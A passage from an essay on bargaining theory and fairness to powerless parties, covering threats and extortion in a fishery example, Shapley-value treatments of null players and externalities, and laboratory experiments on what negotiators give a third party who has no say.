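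In the fishery, harm is cheap. When the present users merely overfish, *d* is 110, and the formula gives the familiar (115, 5). Now suppose they can also blast the reef where the fish breed. This would lower their own earnings to 105 and leave the future users with a repair bill of 40, so the disagreement point would be (105, −40). The gap grows to 145, and the payoffs become

½ × 120 + ½ × 145 = 132.5 and ½ × 120 − ½ × 145 = −12.5.

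The present users conserve the stock and earn 90, and the future users pay them 42.5. The payment exceeds the 30 that conservation is worth because part of it is for leaving the reef alone. The future users end up worse off than if there had been no fishery, no fund and no negotiation.

The fund makes the threat profitable. Without it, the future users have nothing to hand over, so they cannot be extorted. They can still be harmed, because the best outcome for the present users is still plain overfishing, (110, 0). An advocate is exposed to extortion if it has a budget and cares what happens to its clients. The money that lets it pay for conservation also gives other people a reason to threaten the reef, the gorillas or whatever else it protects. An advocate that did not care about its clients would be immune to such threats, but it would be no use to those clients.

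If the advocate refused to pay, the present users would earn 5 less by blasting the reef than the 110 they could earn by overfishing. In a single negotiation, their threat to blast it is therefore not credible unless something binds them to it, as Nash's model assumes. This gives the advocate less protection when the negotiation is repeated. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) studied parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. An advocate that returns every year to renew a conservation agreement has this kind of relationship with the users.

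### Destroying the better agreements

Nash's threats take effect only if the parties never agree. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, point out that people often do damage while they are still bargaining, as when a hostage-taker kills a hostage after a deadline passes. In their own example, a union lets machinery deteriorate during a pay dispute, while management gradually brings in technology that suits the workers less. Each side destroys the outcomes the other likes best, and can do so without losing anything itself.

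In their model, the parties take turns as in Rubinstein's, but on each turn a party may rule out a small part of the possible agreements and then propose any that remains. The possible agreements form an area on a graph with one party's payoff on each axis. If both parties can rule out equally large patches of this area, they settle where a straight line from the disagreement point cuts the original area in half. If one can rule out more than the other, the line divides the area in proportion to how much each can rule out. When the parties are dividing a fixed sum, one that can rule out nine times as much as the other gets 90%.

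This matters even when the law requires the weaker party's consent. Suppose the fishery stays closed unless both sides agree, and neither side can pay the other. The Nash solution gives the future users 30. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, they get about 27 if both sides have equal destructive power, and about 5.5 if the present users have nine times as much. The future users' payoff approaches zero as their relative power does, even though they can still refuse consent.

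Present users can rule out some agreements by depleting the stock before a deal is signed, so that a full recovery is no longer possible. Future users can't do anything similar in return. A right to consent is therefore worth much less if depletion can continue during the talks.

The model probably understates how much gets destroyed. Both players know each other's strength, so they agree at once and destroy nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin expect actual destruction when each side is unsure what the other can do, and suggest that strikes are partly a way of finding this out.

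### Refusing to pay, and punishing threats

The advocate can respond to extortion by committing in advance to ignore it. If the present users are sure that the advocate will never pay extra because of the reef, they gain nothing by threatening it, and the parties return to (115, 5).

The commitment has to come first and the other side has to believe it. If the present users have already hired a contractor with orders to blast the reef unless the money arrives, a refusal leaves the future users with −40 instead of −12.5. Suppose the advocate thinks that they will carry out the threat with probability *p* and will otherwise settle for the ordinary deal, in which the future users get 5. Refusing is better for the future users only if

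5(1 − *p*) − 40*p* > −12.5,

which requires *p* to be below about 39%. A firm policy may still be wise at higher odds, because payment encourages further demands. But then those who lose the reef bear the cost of protecting others from later threats, much as the hens did when their advocate held out for better cages.

An advocate also has to decide what counts as a threat. The present users don't overfish to frighten anyone, and an advocate that refused on principle to pay them to stop would give up the 5 that its clients could have had.

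Laws can make threats less profitable by punishing people who carry them out. Kohlberg and Neyman consider an official whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. The power to refuse is worth about a quarter of their output, which is a measure of the temptation to take bribes. If a baseless refusal brings an expected punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². An expected punishment of half the lost output would cut that value from about 25% of output to about 6%.

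In the fishery, a fine of 35 for blasting the reef would be enough to stop the threat of blasting from adding anything to what the present users get. Carrying out the threat would then leave the present users with 70 and the future users with −40, a gap of 110, which is no larger than the gap from overfishing. A larger fine would not help the future users any further, because the present users could still overfish without paying it.

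### Solutions that give less weight to threats

An arbitrator, or a group of AI agents that agree on a rule beforehand, could also choose a formula that rewards threats less. The *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, might seem to be one. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place.

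The most the vendors can earn together is $680, with the first at the beach and the second at the airport. The cooperative part of the formula gives each of them half of this, $340. The competitive part is based on what would happen if each vendor tried only to outdo the other. Both would go to the beach, where the first would make $300 and the second $100. Half of this $200 difference moves from the second vendor's share to the first's, which leaves them with $440 and $240. To reach these shares, the first vendor takes the beach and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport. The payment depends on the second vendor's ability to go to the beach and take half the trade, despite earning less per customer.

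Kalai and Kalai show that, with transfers, the coco value is the same as Nash's solution with threats. In the fishery it therefore gives (132.5, −12.5). It measures exactly how much extortion is worth and does not limit it.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and AI), Diffractor objects that this rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. Someone who acquires an option that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor traces the problem to one of the coco value's conditions, that having more options never lowers a party's payoff. Kalai and Kalai defend this condition by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish parties for revealing what they can do, since extra options may raise the total payoff. That argument is reasonable when the extra option is a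 better place to sell hot dogs, but much less so when it is the use of explosives.

Diffractor's tentative alternative counts only fallbacks that each party would really want to carry out, given what the other is doing, and splits the surplus equally from there. Overfishing meets this condition but blasting the reef does not, so the fishery returns to (115, 5). Diffractor admits that many games have several such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter adds that parties might change their own preferences before the talks so that they really want to hurt the other side.

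Another proposal that LessWrong users have discussed, the *ROSE value*, does more for the future users. When one party can act and the other can only pay, the payer gives the active party exactly what it could have earned by acting in its own interest, and keeps the rest. The present users get 110 and the future users 10, and threatening to blast the reef has no effect because blasting would earn the present users less than overfishing. In more complicated games, however, a party can still gain something by threatening to punish particular responses. The same rule would also let a buyer pay next to nothing for a loaf the baker would otherwise throw away, because the baker could earn nothing without the buyer.

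| How the solution treats the threat to the reef | With a fund to pay from | Without a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it in full (Nash 1953; with transfers, also the coco value) | (132.5, −12.5) | (110, 0) |
| Counts only fallbacks the parties would want to carry out | (115, 5) | (110, 0) |
| Pays the present users only what they could earn by suiting themselves | (110, 10) | (110, 0) |

The last column is the same throughout because these solutions also guarantee the present users their 110. A ban on extortion stops them from charging the future users for leaving the reef unharmed, but it gives them no reason to leave any fish.

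## Agreements among three or more when one party adds nothing

When two parties negotiate, either one can block an agreement by refusing. With three or more, some may be able to go ahead without the rest. Suppose two companies, A and B, can earn 100 by working together and nothing apart, and a third party, C, cannot increase anyone's earnings. Even if C takes part in the talks, A and B can sign a contract without it.

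Game theorists describe agreements among three or more parties by listing the *worth* of each possible group, which is the total its members can earn by agreeing among themselves, in money or something else they can transfer to each other. Suppose A and B together have a worth of 100, all three parties together also have a worth of 100, and every other group has a worth of 0. C is then a *null player*, a party that adds nothing to the worth of any group. A worker is also a null player if the employer already owns a machine that does the job equally well.

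A null player can still be useful. A group's worth depends on what its members control, regardless of who does the work, so a hen's eggs count towards what the farmer can achieve alone.

### The core and the Shapley value

An agreement is in the *core* if no group could make all its members better off by leaving and acting alone. A and B can earn 100 without C, so they will leave unless they get at least 100 between them. Only 100 is available, so C gets nothing. The same reasoning applies to any null player, since the others can always earn the full amount without it. The core does not determine how A and B split the money. An even split is in the core, and so is a split of 99 to 1.

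The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, assigns each party a single amount. If the parties arrive one at a time, each contributes whatever its arrival adds to the worth of those already present. A party's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
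| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** | **0** |

In general, with *n* parties, party *i* receives the sum, over every group *S* that includes it, of

[(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)],

where *s* is the number of members in *S* and *v* is a group's worth. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which *i* arrives just after the other members of *S* and before everyone else.

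Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the parties divide the full group's entire worth, parties in identical positions get the same payoff, the payoffs from two separate games add up when the games are combined, and a null player gets zero (the *null-player axiom*). *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives another way to see the result. Each group has a dividend, the part of its worth that the smaller groups inside it do not account for, and the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members. In the example, only the group made up of A and B has a dividend, so C gets zero.

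*Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (van den Brink, Funaki and Ju, 2013) recounts a proof by Young (1985) that C gets nothing even without the axiom that stipulates it. Young required instead that a party's payoff depend only on its own contributions. In a game where no group can earn anything, everyone is in the same position and there is nothing to share, so everyone gets zero. C adds nothing in that game or in the game with A and B, so it must get zero in both unless its payoff can depend on something besides what it adds.

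For two parties, the Shapley value splits the surplus equally, so in the fishery with a fund it gives the present users 115 and the future users 5, as the Nash solution does.

### When the agreement harms an outsider

So far the agreement between A and B has left C no worse off. Now suppose that their project pollutes C's water, leaving C worse off by 30. The list of worths includes only one figure for C on its own. If that figure is 0, the list omits the harm. If it is −30, the list includes the harm, but it looks like a loss C already had before the talks, and the Shapley value assigns 50 each to A and B and −30 to C.

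Games in *partition function form*, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, solve this problem by letting a group's worth depend on how everyone else is organised. C gets 0 if A and B stay apart and −30 if they work together. The three together have a worth of 70, which is the project's 100 minus the 30 in damage.

Who should bear the harm is a separate question. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, survey several ways to extend the Shapley value to such games. Most of them first turn C's two possible payoffs into one. The externality-free value uses C's payoff when A and B stay apart. A value by McQuillin, which *Steady Marginality* (2011) describes as the opposite extreme, uses C's payoff when A and B work together. Macho-Stadler and her colleagues proposed an average, which in this example weights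 the two payoffs equally. Myerson's 1977 extension, the earliest, works differently.

| Extension of the Shapley value | C's assumed payoff alone | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 | 40 | 40 | −10 |
| Average | −15 | 42.5 | 42.5 | −15 |
| McQuillin | −30 | 45 | 45 | −20 |
| Myerson | Uses another method | 50 | 50 | −30 |

The externality-free value divides the damage equally, so each party bears 10. Since C suffers all the damage, A and B must each pay C 10. Under Myerson's value they pay nothing. de Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, compare such payments to Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others. They argue that basic principles of fairness narrow the correct payment only to a range around the externality-free value.

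C has no way to collect a tax. These extensions assume that all three parties join the final agreement, but under the first three, A and B would share only 80 to 90, and they can share 100 by leaving C out. If C walks away, the project goes ahead and C loses 30. A and B will therefore reject any agreement that leaves C with more than −30.

C would also lose by paying A and B to stop, since they would want at least 100 and the damage to C is only 30. If the damage were 130, C would gain by paying them anything between 100 and 130, provided it had the money. It would still be at least 100 worse off than if A and B had never met.

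The null-player axiom does not stop C's payoff from falling below zero either. Theorists disagree about which parties count as null when outsiders can be affected. Macho-Stadler and colleagues point out that Myerson's definition can include parties whose cooperation with each other decides what someone else earns. Bolger's stricter 1989 definition covers only parties that have no effect on any group's worth and always get zero on their own. The project can cost C 30 when it is on its own, so C is no longer null under Bolger's definition and the axiom does not apply to it.

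### Adding the threats of smaller groups to the Nash solution

Nash's formula splits the 100 equally among three parties whose disagreement payoffs are zero, so C gets about 33 even though A and B can carry on without C.

Vohra and Ray correct this in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (2025), the latest version of their extension of Nash's theory, by ruling out agreements that a smaller group would block. A group blocks an agreement if it has an alternative that would make all its members better off. Among the agreements that no group blocks, the parties choose the one with the largest product of gains over their individual disagreement payoffs. Like a credible outside option, a group's alternative therefore affects the outcome only if the group would otherwise do worse.

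How the parties split their earnings depends on what a smaller group can threaten. Vohra and Ray require smaller groups to bargain by the same rule as everyone else, so if A and B leave, they have to split their earnings equally. In one of their examples, scaled up here, A and B can earn 80 without C, and all three can earn 100. A and B can each expect 40 from leaving, but they will leave only if both gain. Giving one of them 40 is therefore enough to hold the agreement together, and the other two parties get 30 each.

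When C adds nothing, the same rule gives A 50, B 25 and C 25, even though nobody needs C. This surprising result depends on which threats count as credible. B could offer to leave with A, giving A 60 and keeping 40. Both would be better off, but under the theory this threat is not credible because the split is unequal. If A and B can threaten to leave with any split, only agreements in the core are possible and C gets nothing.

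Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, choose the core agreement with the largest product of payoffs. This rule can be generous to a party that adds a little, but it cannot help one that adds nothing.

| Payoffs to A, B and C | A and B earn 80 alone, all three earn 100 | A and B earn 100 alone, all three earn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, ignoring smaller groups | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
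| Vohra and Ray | 40, 30, 30 (or 30, 40, 30) | 50, 25, 25 (or 25, 50, 25) |
| Compte and Jehiel | 40, 40, 20 | C gets 0 |
| Shapley value | 46.7, 46.7, 6.7 | 50, 50, 0 |

C's 25 therefore comes from a norm of equal division that A and B are assumed to follow even when they are alone. Under this ethic, which Vohra and Ray call pragmatic, the parties get as close to equality as they can without giving any group a reason to leave. Two companies that cared only about money would have no reason to follow the norm.

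In the earlier version of the theory, Ray and Vohra note that a group's threat describes only what its own members would get and has no implications for outsiders. The 2025 version adds external effects, and its example of a pollution treaty shows how an outsider can be in a strong position. Each of three countries benefits from pollution control carried out by any of them. If they are identical, each gets a payoff of about 3.46 when all three cooperate. But a country that leaves gets about 3.50, because the other two still find it worthwhile to cooperate and it benefits from their efforts. Every country is therefore tempted to leave, and the full treaty collapses.

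The country that leaves is powerful because the others want it to control its pollution, and they keep controlling their own after it leaves. C has nothing that A and B want, and their cooperation hurts C. People who will live with the pollution later are at best in C's position, and the treaty example does not include them as players.

### Solutions that give a null player something

Other theorists have replaced the null-player axiom. The simplest alternative is *equal division*, which splits the worth of the full group equally, so a party that adds nothing still gets a full share. It follows from Shapley's other conditions if the party guaranteed to get zero is instead a nullifying player, meaning one whose presence reduces the worth of any group to zero. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) compares the two axioms.

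The *solidarity value*, which Nowak and Radzik proposed in 1994, keeps the arrival procedure but credits each newcomer with the average contribution of everyone present. When C arrives last, the 100 depends on both A and B but not on C, so the average is (100 + 100 + 0)/3, or about 67. C arrives last in a third of the orders, so its share is about 22. The axiom that replaces Shapley's guarantees a party zero only if the average contribution is zero in every group it could belong to.

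The *egalitarian Shapley values*, which Joosten introduced in 1996, mix the Shapley value with equal division. With 30% equal division, A and B each get 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 33.3 = 45, and C gets 10. *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) replaces the null-player axiom with the weaker requirement that a null player get at least zero when the full group's worth is at least zero. It also strengthens equal treatment, so that a more productive party never gets less than a less productive one.

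| Solution | A | B | C | Who is guaranteed what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 0 | A null player gets zero |
| 30% equal division | 45 | 45 | 10 | A null player gets at least zero if the total is not negative |
| Solidarity value | 38.9 | 38.9 | 22.2 | A party gets zero if the average contribution in all its groups is zero |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | A nullifying player gets zero |

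Small changes to these conditions can greatly affect C's payoff. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues propose that a null player's payoff may depend on the total to be shared, but not on how much smaller groups could earn. Combined with Shapley's other three conditions, this permits every mix of the Shapley value and equal division, including those that give equal division a negative weight. With a weight of −30%, A and B would get 55 each and C would have to pay them 10. Dropping the null-player axiom therefore protects C only if another condition rules out making C pay.

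One objection is that these solutions reward people who contribute nothing, at the expense of those who do the work. Theories of justice based on mutual benefit face the same objection. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues reply that the null-player axiom is itself a moral position, since it makes productive contribution the only ground for a claim. Need, vulnerability or belonging to the group might be grounds too. Taken literally, the axiom would justify excluding unemployed people from social security. The objection is also harder to apply to the hen, which counts as contributing nothing only after the farmer has been credited with its eggs.

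The reply works better for some null players than for others. It is hard to see why A and B should owe 10 to a stranger whom their project does not affect, so someone has to decide who belongs to the group. If the group included 1,000 null players, equal division would leave A and B with about 0.1 each. The 30% mix limits this loss, because A and B would keep at least 35 each however many others had a claim, and the null players would share just under 30. A party that stands for all future generations would therefore receive 10 if it counted as one player, but just under 30 if it counted as a thousand.

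The objection is also weaker when the agreement does damage. When the project costs C 30, a mix of 70% externality-free value and 30% equal division gives A and B 35 each and C 0. This leaves C as well off as it would have been without the project, so A and B have compensated it for the damage but given it nothing more.

None of this gives A and B a reason to agree. The 30% mix leaves them with 90 in the harmless case, when they could have 100 without C. However, van den Brink and colleagues designed a bargaining procedure that leads self-interested parties to an egalitarian Shapley value. A rejected offer may end the negotiations for everyone, and the more likely this is, the more equal the outcome. C gets a share because its refusal could deprive the others of their earnings, a power that a null player normally lacks.

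The fishery has the same problem even with a fund to pay from. A 30% mix would raise the future users' payoff from 5 to 21.5, but the present users would get 98.5, less than the 110 they can earn by fishing as they please.

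## What people give a powerless party in experiments

Two companies that care only about money will give nothing to a third party whose consent they don't need. But people often care about other things too, and experimenters have measured how much a powerless party gains from this. Most of these experiments build on the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero. But as Lu and Stancsics recall in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (2024), proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

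These offers could come from kindness or from fear that the responder will veto them. In the *dictator game* the recipient cannot refuse, and many people still give something. Hens and future people are in the recipient's position, except that several people usually have to agree on what to give them.

### Pairs who decide for a third person

*Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) reports an experiment with 144 students in Vienna. In each of 20 rounds, two negotiators had two minutes to divide 72 points among themselves and an outsider. They exchanged numerical offers by computer, anonymously and without words, and if they ran out of time, all three got nothing. The outsider had no say and could not return a favour later, because nobody changed roles during a session.

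If the negotiators care only about their own points, the Nash solution gives them 36 each and the outsider nothing. In the experiment, outsiders got 15.8% on average, or about 11 points, but few agreements were close to this average. After the first five rounds, which Schwaninger set aside as practice, outsiders got nothing in 35.1% of agreements and a full third in 24.4%. Another 10% gave them 12 points, halfway between the two, and hardly any gave them more than a third.

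The negotiators were much more consistent about fairness to each other than to the outsider. They took equal shares in 90.5% of agreements, including 429 of the 456 that gave the outsider anything. None of the 720 opening offers had the proposer give up more points for the outsider than the partner did. Of 890 counteroffers that would have raised the outsider's share, only 31 had the proposer give up more than the partner, while about 350 had the partner give up more. A negotiator could therefore give an outsider 24 points in one round and nothing in the next, depending on the partner. On average, the most a negotiator agreed to give an outsider was 21 points higher than the least.

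Schwaninger also had each student act alone as a dictator, dividing 72 points between themselves and two others. They gave each recipient 17.2% on average, slightly more than outsiders got from pairs. He reviews other experiments on joint giving, which suggest that when people must agree, their generosity depends on each other's. When Panchanathan and colleagues (2013) had two dictators decide independently, only 13% of people gave more if the other did, and 36% gave more to make up for the other's selfishness. Once the dictators could talk and had to keep their promises, they kept equal amounts for themselves in 75% of agreements. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010) found that groups gave outsiders more when they averaged their members' proposals than when they needed a consensus.

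### How much the two negotiators have to care

Schwaninger explains these results by putting concern for others into the Nash solution. In his best-fitting model, which borrows its preferences from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a negotiator's satisfaction is

*u* = own payoff − *α* × (average shortfall) − *β* × (average lead).

The shortfall is how far the negotiator is behind each of the other two people, and the lead is how far the negotiator is ahead of each. The number *α* measures how much the negotiator dislikes being behind, and *β*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the negotiator dislikes being ahead. People dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *α* is never smaller than *β*.

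Suppose both negotiators have equal shares and the outsider has less. If only one negotiator gives the outsider a point, that negotiator loses the point, narrows the lead over the outsider by two points, and falls one point behind the partner. The negotiator's satisfaction changes by −1 + *β* − *α*/2, which is always negative. If both give half a point instead, neither falls behind, and each one's satisfaction changes by −½ + ¾*β*, which is positive if *β* is above ⅔. Someone who cares a good deal about the outsider can therefore refuse to give a point alone but be glad to give half a point when the partner does the same.

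Let *c* be the outsider's fraction of the total, and set the total to 1. With equal shares for the negotiators, each one's satisfaction is

*u* = ¼[(2 − *β*) + (3*β* − 2)*c*].

Everyone gets zero if the negotiators fail to agree, so the Nash solution is the value of *c* that maximises the product of the two negotiators' satisfactions. The outsider gets a third if the two values of *β* add up to at least 4/3, and nothing if their sum is at most 1 + ¾*β*₁*β*₂. If the sum falls in the narrow range between these limits, the outsider gets a share between zero and a third.

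For example, take a negotiator with *β* = 0.45, who would rather give nothing:

| Partner's *β* | Outsider's share |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.85 | about 15% |
| 0.90 | one third |

Moving from an even two-way split to equal thirds lowers the first negotiator's satisfaction by 14%. It raises the partner's by about 3% if the partner's *β* is 0.70 and by 21% if it is 0.90, so the product of their satisfactions rises only in the second case. The negotiator whose satisfaction would change by the larger percentage gets the split they prefer, which is why so many agreements give the outsider either nothing or a third.

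The model accounts for 79% of the variation in what outsiders got, compared with 69% for an alternative in which people compare themselves only with the group's average. Schwaninger estimated each person's *β* from the same negotiations the model is meant to explain, so the fit alone is weak evidence for the model. But people with a higher estimated *β* also gave more as dictators (the correlation is 0.40), which suggests that the estimates reflect real differences between people.

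The order of events, which the model leaves out, also mattered. When the pair did not accept the first offer as it stood, each extra point it gave the outsider was associated with about a third of a point more for the outsider in the final agreement. Generous people tended to make the first offer. Just over half of all agreements came in the last ten seconds, because negotiators who disagreed about the outsider mostly waited for each other to give in.

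### A party that adds nothing but can talk

The outsiders in Vienna were silent, but Lu and Stancsics let all the players talk. Their game had the same payoffs as the example of A, B and C, so two players could earn 100 points together and the third could add nothing. The players had five minutes to bargain in an open chat. The first two could make a valid agreement that left the third out, but an agreement that included the third also needed the third's acceptance. In 60 negotiations among 36 students in Zurich, the third player got something 48 times and received 20 points on average. The most common result was an equal three-way split.

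An egalitarian Shapley value with 60% equal division would also give the null player 20. De Clippel and Rozen (2022) found a similar mixture when they asked uninvolved observers to divide what three players could earn. But a mixture describes any one negotiation poorly, because the null players' payoffs clustered around 0, 10, 20, 30 and a full third. In a survey afterwards, the students disagreed about whether a player who adds nothing should get nothing (the null-player axiom), and many rejected it.

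The chat may explain the difference between 15.8% in Vienna and 20% in Zurich. A larger share of the bargaining talk was about fairness when power was more unequal, and Lu and Stancsics cite an earlier experiment by Murnighan and Roth in which more communication lowered the payoff of a player with a monopoly. But the Zurich students also changed roles from round to round, so a useful player might have had a selfish reason to be generous, expecting to be the null player next time. This probably did not matter much, since the last round looked practically the same as the others.

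The same experiment shows how weakly people respond to bargaining power in general. In three other versions, all three players together could earn 100, and one indispensable player could earn a smaller amount with either of the others alone. Raising that amount from 10 to 90 should make the indispensable player much stronger: the player's Shapley value rises from about 37 to 63, and at 90 every division in the core gives the player at least 80. The player's actual average payoff rose from about 34 to 41.

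This sluggishness helps weak players on average, but some still did badly. Whenever the indispensable player got more than 50, they did so by leaving out one of the others.

### What the responder can see

In Vienna and Zurich, everyone who had to consent could see what the weakest player would get. Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tested what happens when the responder sees only part of the proposal. They recruited 216 students in Tilburg for a three-player ultimatum game. A proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among all three players. A responder could veto the division, and a dummy could do nothing. Each player had to be offered at least 5 points. Before deciding, the responder saw either the whole proposal, only their own share, or only the dummy's share.

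| What the responder saw | Responder's average share | Dummy's average share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole proposal | about 40 | about 10 in later rounds |
| Only the responder's share | about 40 | close to 5 in later rounds |
| Only the dummy's share | 12 to 18 at first, then less | more than the responder's |

The dummy's 10 points are less generous than they look, because 5 of them were compulsory. When the responder could not see the dummy's share, the dummy got only those 5. Responders who did not know what was on offer gained little even from their veto, and they ended up with less than the dummy.

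Proposers seem to have given the dummy a little extra because they expected responders to protect it, but experienced responders never rejected an offer purely for the dummy's sake. When responders could see only the dummy's share, they treated it as a clue to their own. They took a very small share as a sign of a greedy proposer and a large one as a sign of a proposer putting on a show of generosity. In the sessions that rotated through all three conditions, responders rejected 18 of 108 offers when they saw only the dummy's share, compared with 3 of 108 when they saw only their own share and 1 of 108 when they saw every share.

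Players became less generous with practice. According to Schwaninger, proposers and responders mostly settled on equal thirds in the early rounds, before proposers learned to use the advantage of moving first. Güth and other colleagues later ran a three-person ultimatum game outside the laboratory with more than 5,000 newspaper readers, and Schwaninger reports that equal thirds were common there too. Those readers had no earlier rounds to learn from, so their choices are better evidence of how people behave at first than of how professional negotiators behave after years of practice.

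### A little power can be worse than none

*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf and colleagues, 2008) reports that people in a modified ultimatum game lowered their offers as the balance of power moved in their favour, but raised them again when the recipient became completely powerless. Fear of rejection alone would not explain this rise, because it would make offers lowest when the recipient had no power. Handgraaf and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in how people saw the situation, since a completely powerless recipient made them feel responsible. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* describes related work by van Dijk and Vermunt, in which people felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly in a dictator game than in an ultimatum game.

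The recipients did not expect this. They preferred more power to less and especially wanted to avoid having none. An advocate who reasoned the same way might fight for a token right of objection and get its clients worse terms than an appeal to responsibility would have. But the finding is not evidence against real power, because it concerns the step from a little power to none. A right strong enough to stop the boats would be a much larger change.

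It is also hard to reconcile with the result in Tilburg, where the dummy had no power and got almost nothing. One possible explanation is that Handgraaf's subjects dealt with a single recipient, who depended entirely on them. The Tilburg proposers also had to satisfy a responder, and may have thought of the game mainly as a contest with that person. If so, the presence of a stronger party can reduce concern for a weaker one.

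Fear of rejection still explains much of what people offer. In a 2025 experiment based on the ultimatum game, proposers offered fairer divisions when responders could more easily act together to reject an offer. Proposers adjusted as soon as they learned how rejection worked, before any of their offers had been rejected. Where collective action was harder, responders became more willing to accept unfair offers. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) varied the balance of power between proposer and responder and found that this changed people's offers but not how much they were willing to donate.

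*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a 2026 review, compares the ultimatum game with a version in which responders can veto the proposer's share at no cost to themselves. Responders accepted fair offers less often in that version. They were least likely to reject unfair offers in the *impunity game*, where a rejection costs the responder money and leaves the proposer's share intact. A powerless party can only protest in ways that hurt no one else, and most people in that position apparently don't see the point of doing so.

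### Concern that works through someone else's fear

The evidence from Vienna suggests that concern for the weak and fear of rejection, often presented as rival explanations, can work together. The outsider could not reject anything, but a negotiator could hold out on the outsider's behalf until time ran out. A selfish partner then had to choose between sharing and losing everything. In Schwaninger's model, this pressure leads a negotiator with *β* = 0.45, who would rather give nothing, to give a third.

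Tilburg responders could have done the same for the dummy but did not. The rules of the two games may explain much of the difference. A responder who rejects a single final offer gives up about 40 points for certain. A negotiator who can make counteroffers loses nothing by holding out for the first minute and a half, and may never have to carry out the threat. A powerless party is therefore better off if its sympathisers help draft the agreement than if they only vote on the finished text.

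Sympathisers also want others to pay their share. In *I Share, if You Share* (2019), an earlier version of the Vienna study, Schwaninger compares the outsider to people harmed by a sale. When buyers and sellers in laboratory markets can pay extra for a product that does less damage to a third person, they tend to split the extra cost equally. He also cites evidence that concern weakens when each side can see the harm as the other's responsibility. His political example is the European Union's asylum policy, where citizens care about what happens to refugees but also care a great deal about whether other countries take their share. If two students insist on equal contributions, several hundred boat owners can be expected to do the same, and they will find it much harder to check on one another.

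### From students to fish, hens and software

In all of these experiments, the recipients were fellow participants, usually students like the givers, rather than animals or unborn people. Both sides' payoffs were in the same points, so everyone could see what an equal share would be. There is no obvious equal share between a farmer and 10,000 hens, or between this generation and all later ones.

Also, nobody had the money before the negotiation, and in most of the games everyone got nothing if they failed to agree. Schwaninger notes that bargainers depart from equal splits when one of them has a prior claim. Boat owners who have always fished as they please will probably regard the 110 they earn from overfishing as theirs, so that conservation feels to them like a loss rather than a smaller gain.

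Future users are better placed than the laboratory outsider in one respect. Negotiators in the laboratory lose a point for every point they give the outsider, whereas present users who conserve lose 20 and the future users gain 30. Suppose the present users decide as one person with the preferences in Schwaninger's model, adapted to two parties. Their satisfaction is 110 − 110*β* if they overfish and 90 − 60*β* if they conserve, so they conserve voluntarily if *β* is above 0.4. They would give away money one for one only if *β* were above 0.5.

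In the Vienna negotiations, students who gave nothing as dictators had an estimated average *β* of about 0.38, and those who divided the points equally had about 0.68. If present users cared as much about future users as those students cared about a stranger in the same laboratory, many would conserve the fishery without any bargaining. So many real fisheries have been overfished, however, which suggests that present users care less than that, or that each waits for the others to conserve first.

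Tilburg proposers gave the dummy, the player with no say, more when someone with a veto could see the dummy's share. How a powerless party is treated is also harder to see outside the laboratory. Shoppers mostly cannot see how hens live, and the full effects of a fishing quota may not be visible until everyone who agreed to it has retired. Publishing the terms would help only if someone whose consent matters reads them and cares how the powerless party is treated.

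The negotiators in these experiments gave because of how they felt about being ahead, but a company's AI agent may have instructions to get the best terms for the company and no reason to give weight to anyone else. In Schwaninger's model, such an agent has a *β* of 0. Because the partner's *β* is never above 1, the outsider then gets nothing, however generous the partner is. Developers could build in some concern for third parties, but an agent that has it will still negotiate with others that do not.

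## Whether a contract for mutual benefit can protect those who cannot contribute

An agent that cares only about its own payoff gives a powerless party nothing. Many people would call that unjust, but an old theory of justice, *justice as mutual advantage*, may allow it. The theory holds that rules of justice are terms that self-interested parties would each gain by accepting. On this view, people respect property and keep promises because each of them does better when everyone does so. Much of the theory's appeal is that it assumes very little human kindness, but it also seems to leave out anyone whose cooperation the others don't need.

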